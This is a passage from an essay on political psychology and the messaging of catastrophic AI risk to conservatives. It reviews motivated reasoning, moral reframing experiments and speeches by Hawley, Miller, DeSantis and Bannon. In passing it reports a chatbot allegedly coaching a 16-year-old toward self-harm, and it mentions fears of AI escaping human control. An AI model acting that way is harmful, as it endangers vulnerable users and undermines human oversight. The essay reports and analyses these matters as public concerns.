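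Overall, 59% of respondents got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, people who were better with numbers did better, and politics made no difference. On the gun question, politics made a large difference, especially among people who were better with numbers. The researchers' model estimated that, among people who had answered seven questions correctly on a numeracy test, partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the right answer favoured their side than if it went against it. Among people who had answered three correctly, the difference was 25 points.

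Kahan and colleagues call this pattern motivated numeracy. Skilled partisans accepted the tempting wrong answer when it pleased them, like everyone else, but when it displeased them they went back to the numbers and found the right one, which less skilled partisans often couldn't do. The statistical support for this pattern is fairly thin. Polarisation was 20 points greater among skilled partisans, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as low as four.

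### The replications

The claim that numerical skill widens the political gap has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count six independent teams that failed to reproduce it, three that got mixed results and one, in Australia, that succeeded. Some of the failures were weak tests. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017) noted that one early attempt used 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative, and so provided almost no evidence about conservatives.

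Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own test to meet that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers had agreed that it was representative enough. Participants saw the original numbers attached to one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped equally whether it did or not. On gun control, politics shifted the less numerate half more, by 19 points compared with about two for the more numerate half, though this reversal could be chance.

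Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that more numerate people made smaller errors, but in the same political direction. In a conference poster, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported that ideological bias dropped significantly when participants received a simplified version of the number problem. The replications don't justify the conclusion campaigners have sometimes drawn from Kahan's work, that there is no point in explaining evidence to educated opponents. However, the partisan gap itself still appeared in the largest test.

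### The Bayesian reply

Even that gap may have little to do with loyalty. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed the climate research in 2019 and concluded that it fitted another account equally well, in which people try to be accurate but differ in what they regard as credible evidence. This is known as the Bayesian reply, after the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

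odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the danger is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

In this example with invented numbers, a panel of scientists announces that AI could escape human control. Ann and Bob both think the announcement is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ann previously thought the danger was 50% likely, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Bob thought it was 10% likely, so his odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 49. Carol also started at 10%, but she believes scientists would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, to attract funding, so she stays at 10%. Someone who saw only the three final figures might well accuse Bob and Carol of protecting their identities.

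This reply may also apply to the gun-control table, though that looks like a harder case because prior beliefs about guns have no bearing on what the table showed. Sensible people check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Someone who was sure that gun bans reduce crime, and who hastily read the table as showing the opposite, would have reason to look again. Skilled people would then find their mistake more often, even without any group loyalty. One of the original results gives some support to this explanation. A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it was that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected a ban to fail.

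Group identity and factual belief are usually correlated, as *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) points out, so an experiment that sorts people by politics also sorts them by what they already believe. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine the two usual designs, in which researchers either reverse a study's conclusion or attribute the same information to different parties. Both designs change more than how welcome the information is, because the reader may also find a reversed conclusion less plausible or trust a different party less as a source.

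Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their position on the subject beforehand. With that position held constant, participants were still about eight points more accurate when the correct answer was politically welcome, and a further six points more accurate when it matched their prior belief. So prior belief matters, but it doesn't fully explain the effect of identity in these data. A defender of the Bayesian reply can still object that a single question doesn't capture everything a person believes about immigration or the police.

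### Data that would separate the two accounts

*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same team, lists three limitations of earlier studies. They mostly recorded people's identities instead of their specific prior beliefs, had no unbiased standard for comparison, and asked what people thought of the evidence instead of what they believed after seeing it. A better experiment would first ask people how likely they think a claim is, then give them a signal that is right three times out of four. The rule above can then be used to calculate exactly how much each person should change their estimate. If Democrats and Republicans both change theirs by that amount, different starting points explain their disagreement. If each side moves too little on unwelcome signals and too far on welcome ones, different starting points cannot fully explain it.

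Researchers could also keep the evidence the same but tell some respondents that friends will see their answers, and pay others for accuracy. If identity-protective cognition is at work, the political gap should grow with an audience and shrink with payment. If people are already doing their best to be accurate, their answers should hardly change. However, payment may only stop people from supporting their side with answers they never believed.

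A campaigner would act differently depending on the result. Carol needs evidence from somebody she trusts. A person protecting their standing needs to know that accepting the evidence isn't "akin to betrayal of their cultural group", as Kahan put it in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012). A respected conservative who warns conservatives about AI might satisfy both needs, so that messenger's success wouldn't show which account is correct. Arguments matched to the listener's values fit Kahan's account better. On the Bayesian account, they could change what people want done about a danger, but they give no new reason to think it likely.

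### An issue without settled sides

Kahan and colleagues stress that identity-protective cognition is rare. Americans don't divide along cultural lines over antibiotics or radiation from mobile phones. On such subjects, people mostly rely on others they trust to be knowledgeable, and those who reason better reach better conclusions. The theory therefore predicts little difference between groups on catastrophic AI risk as long as no group treats a position on it as a sign of membership. The weak link between party and worry in the 2024 Pew data fits this prediction, but the link could also be weak because people had hardly thought about the subject.

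Douglas and Wildavsky's older theory, by contrast, seems to predict that people's worldviews will affect their judgment before any leader has told them what their side thinks, if they can see for themselves that a warning threatens markets or justifies more government.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), by O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, offers a partial test. It reports a survey from 2021, well before ChatGPT, of 3,524 American adults and, for comparison, 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI. The survey measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from Kahan's scales, along with general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and regulated by the government. They answered for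 AI in general and for uses such as medical diagnosis, policing and weapons.

The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that infers each value from several survey answers. The full model explained 20% of the variation in support for government regulation. Without the direct links from the four values to the attitudes, it explained 8%, even though it still included political orientation, age, income and other characteristics. The values therefore explained variation that the usual demographic questions did not. Some of this gain means little, though, because one of the items measuring scepticism about technology, "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", is nearly a question about AI already. The comparison also removes all four values together, so it doesn't show how much Kahan's two scales contribute.

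Individualists were more favourable to using AI, as they are to most technologies. Egalitarians were also more favourable, the opposite of their usual position and of what cultural theory predicts. Their support extended even to AI weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to soften social hierarchies, and that the survey's mention of keeping soldiers out of danger may have won support for the weapons. It seems at least as likely that few egalitarians had yet heard the case against AI from people they identify with. The public's answers barely varied between uses of AI, while the students' varied a good deal, which suggests that much of the public had no settled view.

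This evidence is about AI in general, since no question concerned extinction or losing control. The model also assumes that values shape attitudes to AI. The survey results don't prove this, because models with different causal assumptions could fit the same answers. Views may also have changed since 2021, for example among American egalitarians who were relaxed about AI then but have since heard Bernie Sanders talk about it.

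Conservatives were less favourable than liberals to using AI, but also less favourable to having the government regulate it. People who had high incomes, worked in analytical jobs or lived in cities saw more personal benefit in AI and wanted more regulation. Across the whole public sample, the benefits people expected strongly predicted their support for using AI, but were much less related to their support for governing it. Many conservatives may therefore need little persuading that AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Persuading them to give a government agency power over AI is likely to be harder, and describing the technology as more frightening would not address their objection to regulation.

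## Moral reframing and its record in experiments

Many conservatives distrust AI but dislike giving the government power over it, so a campaigner might argue for regulation using conservative values. Psychologists call this moral reframing, which means arguing for a position using moral values that the audience holds but the position's usual supporters stress less. Most experiments on the technique take their list of values from moral foundations theory.

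### Moral foundations theory

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed the theory in the 2000s. They hold that people judge right and wrong mostly by quick intuition, and that these intuitions come from a few basic concerns, or foundations. The usual list has five, and some versions add liberty as a sixth. Researchers measure how much each one matters to a person with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used the questionnaire to fit a chatbot's arguments to each listener. The table paraphrases some of the items they used.

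| Foundation | Concern | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from harm | Compassion for people who suffer is the most important virtue |
| Fairness | Equal treatment and justice | Laws should above all treat everyone fairly |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | I am proud of my country's history |
| Authority | Duty, rank and obedience | All children need to learn respect for authority |
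| Purity | Keeping body and sacred things clean | Disgusting acts are wrong even when nobody gets hurt |

*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) builds on surveys showing that American liberals endorse care and fairness more than conservatives do, while conservatives more strongly endorse loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers call these last three the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. Conservatives also value care and fairness. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) scored 375 Americans on the foundations from 0 to 5. Liberals averaged 3.7 on care and fairness and 1.8 on the binding foundations, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9. The two groups differ mainly over the binding foundations.

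The theory therefore allows two predictions about persuasion. If conservatives respond only to binding arguments, the ordinary warning about harm and injustice won't persuade them. If they respond to all five foundations, it should persuade them too, and a binding argument may add little.

### Objections to the theory

Some of the questionnaire's items are close to political opinions. A person can be devoted to their country without being proud of its history, and American liberals are probably more likely to say they aren't proud of it, so the loyalty score partly measures the politics it is supposed to explain. The questionnaire also includes a question about whether being good at mathematics is relevant to morality, to catch respondents who choose high numbers for everything. When Jansson and Strimling put people who had failed such checks back into their data, an unexpected link appeared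 between binding scores and being persuaded by care and fairness arguments. The people who rated mathematics as morally relevant produced that link.

The theory is meant to apply everywhere, but the contrast between liberals and conservatives is a finding about particular political systems. All the experiments in this section had American participants. A loyalty argument that appeals to an American conservative might appeal to a socialist in a country where the left led the struggle for independence.

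A harder problem is that politics may shape people's moral foundations rather than follow from them. Jansson and Strimling cite recent evidence that people adjust their moral judgments to fit their political beliefs, but consider the question open. If that evidence is right, the values a campaigner appeals to may shift once a party takes a position on AI, and an argument that worked before could stop working.

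### How to reframe an argument

A campaigner finds a value that the audience holds, identifies a true consequence of the issue that affects this value, and builds the argument on it. Robb Willer applied this method to climate change in an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy and civil society (Stanford PACS, 2020). For conservatives, he suggested appealing to national traditions of conservation or to the need to keep "pure and sacred habitats" free of pollution.

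For catastrophic AI risk, the value might be loyalty. The consequence would be that a company which loses control of its AI endangers its own countrymen, and the argument would be that the company owes its country better. Identifying the consequence is the main safeguard against misleading people, because a campaigner who can't find a true one that bears on the value has no argument to reframe.

People seldom reframe arguments this way unprompted. In a later set of studies, Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked 93 liberals who favoured same-sex marriage to write an argument that would persuade conservatives, and offered those who succeeded entry into a $50 draw. Only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 74% appealed to care or fairness and 34% contradicted a conservative value outright. Conservatives writing for liberals did no better. Yet when other participants saw a reframed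 argument beside an ordinary one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives correctly picked the reframed one as more persuasive to the other side.

Some people recognise moral reframing and still don't want to use it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals about using the technique. Those in favour thought it would work, while those against worried about their integrity, because it can mean arguing from values they don't hold.

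### The founding experiments

After finding that liberals saw the environment in moral terms more than conservatives did, Feinberg and Willer checked which values environmentalists appealed to. Their assistants rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper op-eds, and found more appeals to care than to any other moral foundation. They then recruited 308 people through Craigslist and randomly gave each one of three texts. One described the destruction of nature and the need to protect it, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked land. Another described contamination and the need to clean it up, with pictures of smog, a forest full of rubbish and a person drinking dirty water. The third was a history of neckties.

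The more conservative participants scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes after reading the purity text than after the care text, and 0.39 points higher than after the text about neckties. Liberals' attitudes hardly differed between the texts, so the purity text nearly closed the gap between the two groups. It also raised conservatives' belief in global warming, which is hard to explain on the Bayesian account, where a matched argument gives people no new reason to think a danger is real. But the texts differed in more than their moral language. The dirty drinking water in the purity text is a nearer and more personal harm than the dead reef in the care text, and conservatives may have responded to that.

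In later studies, the pair applied the method to four other issues, including two conservative causes recast for liberals. Participants rated their support on a five-point scale.

| Position | Audience | People in the study | Matched argument | Compared with | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law | Conservatives | 258 | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness argument | 0.38 |
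| High military spending | Liberals | 306 | Fairness: the army lets poor people advance | Loyalty and authority argument | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | 261 | Loyalty: gay couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness argument | 0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | 261 | Loyalty, as above | Text on skiing | 0.52 |
| English as the official language | Liberals | 278 | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Text on neckties | 0.42 |

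Half a point on a five-point scale is a large shift for a text of about 300 words, but the estimates are imprecise. The true effect of the loyalty argument for same-sex marriage, compared with the text on skiing, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.02 points. In the health care study, support for universal coverage in general rose by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

The "conservatives" in these results were also only mildly conservative. The researchers estimated effects for someone one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) to the right of the average participant. Because their volunteers leaned left, that person scored only about 4.4 in the environmental study, 4.7 in the health care study and 4.9 in the marriage study, on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Campaigners can therefore learn little from these results about how committed Trump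 supporters would react. The liberal audiences scored about 1.9, so the tests on liberals did involve people with firm views.

### Later tests

Voelkel and Feinberg (2018), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, applied the method to the 2016 presidential election. They tested one argument that Donald Trump was disloyal and another that he was unfair, and the loyalty argument reduced conservatives' support for him more. The pattern was weaker in their second study. The key test, whether the more effective argument depends on the listener's politics, fell short of statistical significance on all three measures, though narrowly on one.

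Kaplan, Vaccaro and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test during the pandemic, reported in *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They preregistered the experiment, committing to their hypotheses and analyses beforehand. They analysed results from 597 self-described conservatives, each of whom watched one of five three-minute videos. One presented masks as a way to protect the community and America, and another as a way to stay free of government lockdowns. A third gave scientific information, a fourth combined all three approaches, and the fifth didn't mention masks.

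The loyalty video reduced opposition to masks compared with the unrelated video, and the difference was still there a week later. The effect was small, since the choice of video explained about 2% of the variation in people's beliefs. The science video made no significant difference, but the researchers didn't compare the two videos directly, so it's unclear whether the loyalty video worked better. In the planned analyses, no video changed how often people reported wearing a mask.

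The liberty video's failure is more instructive for anyone warning about AI. Kaplan and colleagues had good reason to expect it to work, because in their earlier survey, conservatives' most common reason for not wearing a mask was that it was their choice. But matching that value was not enough, because the argument that masks preserve freedom depends on believing that masks work, and many viewers didn't. An appeal to protect the nation from uncontrollable AI has the same weakness with listeners who think AI will stay controllable.

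Jansson and Strimling addressed a different flaw, which is that a study using one text for each value can't easily separate the effect of the value from the quality of the text. They wrote short binding arguments and short care or fairness arguments for nine positions, from banning pornography to universal health care. Participants rated each position from −100 to 100, then rated it again a week later, after reading either one kind of argument or none. Compared with people who read none, conservatives moved 8.0 points towards the positions after binding arguments and 9.2 after care and fairness arguments. Liberals moved 8.9 points towards them after care and fairness arguments and 2.2 points away after binding ones, though the movement away may be chance.

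These results support the second of the two predictions. Care and fairness arguments worked on both liberals and conservatives, and arguments written in supposedly conservative terms had no extra effect on conservatives. Participants took the survey in 2018, and the samples were modest enough that a small advantage for binding arguments could have gone undetected. On three of the nine issues, the binding arguments moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, which suggests that the individual argument matters a good deal.

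Pooled results also support only modest expectations. Across more than 700 studies of messages matched to people's motives, including personality and goals as well as moral values, matched messages were more persuasive on average, but the benefit varied widely. It was largest when the alternative was a message that conflicted with the audience's motives, so some of the apparent benefit of matching may come from the harm done by mismatched messages. The environmental experiment hints at this, since conservatives who read the care text scored about 0.2 points below those who read about neckties. A campaigner might get much of the benefit just by removing whatever offends the audience.

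A pooled analysis of 76 American experiments on climate change, with 76,033 participants, found that messages and other interventions had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. The effect did not differ significantly by type of intervention or by participants' politics. The analysis covered much more than moral reframing, but it gives no sign that any approach works much better than the others.

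### Conversations with GPT-4o

Unlike a leaflet, which can fit a group's values only on average, a chatbot can ask each person what they value. Crabtree and colleagues tested this approach on support for transgender rights in November 2024, randomly assigning 2,877 American adults to either a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o or no conversation. Everyone had already filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The researchers gave GPT-4o each person's answers and instructed it to argue from that person's main values over about six exchanges. For example, it cited the positions of medical associations to people who valued authority and religious teaching on human dignity to those who valued purity.

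Immediately afterwards, people who had talked with the chatbot rated transgender people about 4 to 5 points warmer on a 100-point scale than the other group did. Their agreement with statements supporting transgender rights was about 0.1 standard deviations higher, and their willingness to sign a petition or take similar action was about 0.25 standard deviations higher. More people dropped out of the conversation group (12.2%) than the other group (1.5%), and those who disliked the subject may have been more likely to leave. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but under the most pessimistic assumptions, only the effect on willingness to act did.

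A week later, the researchers reached 1,155 of the participants, and after adjustment none of the effects was clearly different from zero. In their most thoroughly adjusted estimates, the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 to 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. The effect on agreement with the statements stayed at 0.09, but with so few people left, the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance.

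The experiment can't show that matching people's values caused any of this, because no participant talked to a chatbot that ignored their values. GPT-4o also followed its instructions loosely. A second AI model rated the transcripts, and fairness was the dominant theme in about nine out of ten, whatever the person valued. GPT-4o used both of a person's top two foundations in 36% of conversations and neither in 16%. Warmth rose about 4.8 points more where both matched than where neither did, but matches were not randomly assigned, and people whose values suit a fairness argument may be easier to persuade on this subject anyway. The researchers adjusted for people's fairness scores, care scores and ideology, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) finds a similar link in ordinary online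 discussions, but has the same difficulty establishing cause.

People who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority changed their attitudes less than others did. Moral reframing is meant to persuade these people, and a chatbot that keeps returning to fairness is not a proper test of whether reframing works on them.

### Conservatives and medical AI

The experiments closest to AI risk tried to make conservatives less worried about AI. In Study 1 of *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) first surveyed 400 Americans about AI that diagnoses disease and AI that drives cars. The more socially conservative people were, the less comfortable they felt relying on either and the riskier they thought both were. The relationship was weak, between 0.1 and 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

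Study 2 asked 417 people how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to flying planes. Conservatives trusted it slightly less with tasks where failure would have serious consequences, and no less with the others. Study 3 randomly assigned 502 people to consider either a self-driving car or music recommendations, and more conservative participants perceived greater risk only in the car. Castelo and Ward conclude that conservatives are warier of AI because they perceive more risk in it, though they acknowledge that these correlations can't prove it.

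Study 4, on moral reframing, recruited 400 people, each of whom read one of two arguments for using AI in health care. The purity argument was that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and the fairness argument was that it would give people more equal access to good care.

| Average support for AI in health care | Purity argument | Fairness argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 6.76 | 6.51 |
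| Liberals | 7.07 | 7.90 |

The small difference among conservatives was well within chance, but liberals supported medical AI significantly less after the purity argument. Conservatism predicted lower support among people who read the fairness argument but not among those who read the purity argument. It would therefore be accurate to say that reframing closed the political gap, but it did so by lowering support among liberals. That is a drawback for any campaign whose conservative message also reaches liberals, and a reason to check which side moved whenever a study reports less polarisation.

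Only about 54 conservatives contributed to the comparison, too few to rule out a useful benefit. For Study 5, Castelo and Ward therefore recruited 200 conservatives and strengthened the conservative text, which now appealed to purity, to innovation as an American tradition, and to a patriotic duty to keep Americans healthy. The liberal text appealed to fairness and care. Average support was 6.23 after the conservative text and 6.26 after the liberal one. With 188 people left after exclusions, the study was large enough to make an advantage of more than about 0.3 standard deviations for the conservative text unlikely, but an advantage the size of the average climate effect would have been too small to detect.

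Neither study included a control group that read no argument, so the two texts may have raised conservatives' support equally or not at all. Castelo and Ward suggest that the argument might have worked better coming from a trusted conservative than from university researchers. They also note that conservatives may dislike the companies that make AI more than the technology itself. Castelo and Ward deliberately reported their null results, but researchers often leave such results unpublished, so the published record may make moral reframing look more reliable than it is.

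### From medical AI to catastrophe

These null results don't show that a morally reframed warning about catastrophe would fail. Castelo and Ward asked conservatives to accept something they were wary of, whereas a warning would encourage them to act on wariness they already have. Medical AI also offers the reader a personal benefit, which a treaty or a licensing law doesn't. The data were collected before ChatGPT's release, when few participants could have had much experience talking to an AI, and the gap in concern between the parties may have changed since.

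The results and Jansson and Strimling's findings do count against the stronger claim that conservative moral language persuades conservatives on any topic. The successes with masks and same-sex marriage show that it can help, but campaigners would have to test separately whether it helps with AI.

No moral reframing study appears to have directly tested messages about catastrophic AI risk. The closest is Study 1 by Castelo and Ward, in which participants read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and hurt people. Every participant read this passage, so its effect is unknown. Afterwards, conservatives rated self-driving cars and medical AI as riskier than liberals did, but they did not rate AI in general as significantly riskier.

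A direct test would need to measure separately how likely people think a catastrophe is and whether they want a law to prevent one. If conservatives mainly object to regulation, a reframed warning could succeed by changing only their view of the law, and a study that measured only fear of AI would miss that effect.

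## Warnings in conservative and populist terms

Conservatives have written many warnings about AI. Their speeches and letters show which values they appeal to, and whether those values lead them to fear that AI could escape human control. Often the values lead them instead to fear that a few companies will control AI and use it to rule everyone else. Both fears can justify the same law, but someone who holds only the second has no reason to object to a superintelligence controlled by people they trust.

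### Geoffrey Miller's five arguments

In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which drew about 1,200 people, including many Trump administration staff. He argued that artificial superintelligence would ruin five things his listeners cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion.

His argument about survival was the standard warning with few changes. He said that the head of every major AI company has warned of extinction, and that most AI safety experts put the odds at 20% or more. He also claimed that the more people know about AI, the higher the odds they generally give. He offered no data for this, and when challenged he narrowed the claim to people who know more about AI risk. Even that version proves little, since people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject.

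Miller then said that many people seem unconcerned about extinction, so he would spend the rest of the talk on the industry's best case, in which humanity survives. His other four arguments therefore don't depend on AI escaping control. They give listeners who find extinction far-fetched other reasons to want the same ban, but they don't make extinction more believable.

On education, Miller began with students who use AI to cheat, which had led him to return to pencil-and-paper exams. He then predicted that superintelligent tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area and give the industry "total educational and ideological control" over future generations. This prediction assumes that companies can control their AI very well, while a few minutes earlier he had feared that they couldn't. The two arguments are compatible because they describe different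 futures, but a parent persuaded by the one about tutors might simply ask for a conservative tutor.

Miller's argument about work compared AI to immigration. He said conservatives who want to keep out foreigners were letting "alien intelligences" into the country through its data centres, where they would multiply, take jobs and never assimilate. This comparison is closer to the technical worry than his other cultural arguments are, because an AI that won't assimilate is roughly one whose makers failed to give it human aims, and an AI that copies itself freely would be hard to remove. However, the comparison assumes that a superintelligence would have alien aims, which a doubtful listener needs explained. It also depends on hostility to immigrants, and Miller's partisan wording soon caused a dispute among people who work on AI safety.

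He then predicted permanent unemployment for everybody within a few decades, followed by a welfare state costing $20 trillion a year. Husbands would no longer be breadwinners, and families would lose the economic ties that hold them together. AI that did exactly what its owners asked could cause all of this, so a listener might reasonably prefer a law reserving some jobs for people to a ban on superintelligence.

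On marriage, Miller warned that people who got used to an ideal artificial partner would lose interest in human ones. He advises a matchmaking company that uses AI, and he mentioned this work to show that he opposes superintelligence rather than all AI. But companies already sell artificial companions, and a ban on superintelligence would not stop them. His last argument, that the industry is building a false god, belongs with the religious warnings.

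Miller ended by calling for a worldwide halt, enforced by treaties, and for a campaign to shame the developers as traitors to their species and nation. He answered the objection that China would build superintelligence anyway by saying that the two countries were racing off a cliff.

### Work and the common man

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave a speech at the same conference on the worth and liberty of "the common man". His office's release, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), presents it as a warning about transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Hawley quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley treated "a few of us" as the key phrase and argued that people who seek to rise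 above ordinary human life must look down on farmers and construction workers, who make their living by physical work.

His argument about liberty was more practical. Hawley said that every recent innovation from the technology industry had moved power "from us to them", and that AI would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work, then factory and service workers. He argued that a man without work can't support a family or be independent, and so "is not free". Hawley therefore wanted the law to reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, making contracts and advising on critical medical treatment.

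*The American Conservative* magazine objected that transhumanism is "a fringe notion" and the wrong enemy for conservatives. If that is right, Hawley misjudged the industry's motives, but his economic argument still holds, because truckers would lose their jobs regardless of what the engineers believe.

The argument needs another step to get from lost jobs to lost control, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has supplied it. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), an essay by Jon Stokes in a conservative magazine, quotes him as saying that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value". People whom nobody needs as workers, taxpayers or soldiers have little to bargain with. Hawley expects the owners of AI to gain the power that everyone else loses. A warning about catastrophe would also have to argue that the owners might then lose that power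 to their machines, which Hawley doesn't do.

Hawley has since taken his message about work to several audiences. In a June op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), he dropped the subject of transhumanism and described work as what the Puritans called a "calling". He rejected the industry's proposal of a universal basic income: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." That month he also told the Teamsters, a large union, that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass" (Axios, *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda*, 2026).

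Hawley also opened the 2026 gala of American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vice President JD Vance. American Compass (2026) summarised his theme as how America's "founding covenant" should guide AI policy. Brad Littlejohn, a policy adviser at the group, made a more tactical argument to the news site NOTUS after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. He expected Democrats to "score some wins off of AI backlash" and more Republicans to "try to find their voice" on the subject.

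### Children and the off switch

Hawley calls AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" in his op-ed, although its title suggests a warning about AI escaping control. He writes that the most dangerous frontier is "your child's bedroom", not the boardroom or the battlefield. He tells the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. According to his parents, the chatbot coached him in making a noose. Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 22 to 0.

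A campaigner could draw two conclusions from this case. One is that companies which put profit before children's safety can't be trusted to police themselves when they build something more powerful. That is a sound reason for outside oversight and roughly Hawley's view. The other is that developers can't reliably control how their systems behave. This is closer to the fear of losing control, but a chatbot that harms a child isn't resisting anyone's attempt to stop it, so the campaigner would need further evidence that the problem grows more dangerous as systems become more capable. A parent could also support the GUARD Act, see it become law and consider the matter closed, while companies went on building superintelligence.

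Hawley supports some measures more closely related to catastrophic risk. In 2025 he said the government should inspect all of the most advanced AI systems, and his office lists an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act among his bills. But he mentioned the inspections in only one sentence of a long speech, and went on to say that protecting children should be "our lodestar".

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, appeals to an inherited way of life that machines shouldn't replace. In NTD's *DeSantis Announces ‘Individual Bill of Rights’ to Protect Floridians From AI* (2025), he welcomes technology that will "enhance the human experience" but not technology that will "supplant" it. Rachel Bovard, another speaker at the 2025 conference, similarly told Stokes that AI was welcome as a tool "to supplement human flourishing", but she opposes it as a substitute for human knowledge,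 relationships or craft. Their objection covers AI that replaces people, but it doesn't obviously cover AI that serves them well for years and then can't be stopped.

DeSantis has also spoken about the possibility of losing control of AI. "There needs to be a way to pull the plug," he said in March 2026, according to the Florida broadcaster WUSF (2026), and he rejected the idea that machines would do harm and nobody could do anything about it. Few elected conservatives have described this fear so plainly. His legislation addressed more immediate concerns. The state Senate voted 35 to 2 for a bill that would, among other things, let parents control their children's use of chatbots, and it separately approved limits on how data centres affect other customers' utility bills. The chatbot bill stalled in the Florida House. DeSantis tried to revive it in a special session, according to Bloomberg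 Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026), but it had failed by May.

### Elites and self-government

Steve Bannon combines the two fears more than Hawley does. AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns* reported that on his podcast he called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind" and said it could "crush the working class". He told Stokes that the basic question was "Who controls the country?" and whether the "tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that he said in September 2026 that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". He also fears the technology itself, and told Stokes, "Once you're down this path, it can't be reversed."

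In October 2025 Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A signatory could therefore be concerned about controlling the machine or about self-government.

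The Humans First letter of May 2026, which Bannon also signed, appealed more to self-government. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes its complaint that America did not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public "without safeguards or accountability". This is probably the strongest of the conservative arguments about catastrophic risk, because listeners don't have to believe that disaster is likely, only that it is possible and that nobody asked their permission. The argument also applies directly to losing control of AI, since voters can correct most political mistakes at the next election but couldn't correct that one.

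However, the argument from self-government only addresses who should decide about superintelligence. If voters chose to go ahead with it, the objection would no longer apply, but the danger would remain. The officials who approved AI models under the letter's proposal would also be unelected. Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of an AI safety bill in Utah, complained about interference by "an unelected federal bureaucrat" when the White House opposed the bill.

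The signatories addressed part of this problem by comparing AI to technologies that are already regulated. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes them noting that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and that aircraft systems need rigorous certification. Conservatives accept both, so government approval of AI needn't look like a new kind of state power. The comparison is weaker on the technical side, because inspectors know how to test an aircraft, but no test can yet establish that a very capable AI will stay under control. The dangers in the letter are also mostly things people might do with AI, such as designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure and manipulating markets, so a reader could accept all of it without believing that AI might act against everyone's wishes.

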